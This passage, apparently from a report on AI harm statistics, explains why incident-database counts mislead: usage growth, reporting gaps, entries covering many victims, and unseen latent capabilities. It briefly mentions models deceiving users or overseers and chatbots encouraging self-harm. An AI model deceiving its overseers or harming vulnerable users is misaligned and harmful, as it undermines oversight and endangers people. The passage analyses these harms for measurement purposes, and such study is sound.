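Booth (2026) writes in *TIME* that reports of AI harms rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. If use had doubled each year and the share of harms reported had stayed the same, harm per use would have fallen by 25% a year. It would have fallen further if journalists had become more interested in AI and reported a larger share of harms. The number of reports alone therefore doesn't show whether AI became more dangerous or just more widely used.

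Reporting gaps lead to undercounts of both unintentional and intentional harm. News-based databases favour dramatic events with a human story, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that they are likely to miss technical incidents in which a model deceives its users or overseers. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* adds that harms which build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report. Both gaps make unintentional harm look rarer than it is. Intentional harm is undercounted too, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, embarrassed victims often don't report fraud and a successful influence operation stays secret. Nobody knows which kind of harm is undercounted more. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, also warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

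A single entry in an incident database can represent one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in American users, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024, representing two people, and 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Almost all of that increase must come from a few entries that each describe many users, one of which draws on a statement by OpenAI. Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating harm and use separately, and not reporting a trend when the evidence is too weak.

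Better counting of incidents would still provide little information about latent capabilities. Databases record incidents after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed, so they have no entry for a dangerous ability that nobody has used. If a criminal does use it, the incident will probably be recorded as intentional harm by a human, with no indication that the ability surprised the developer.
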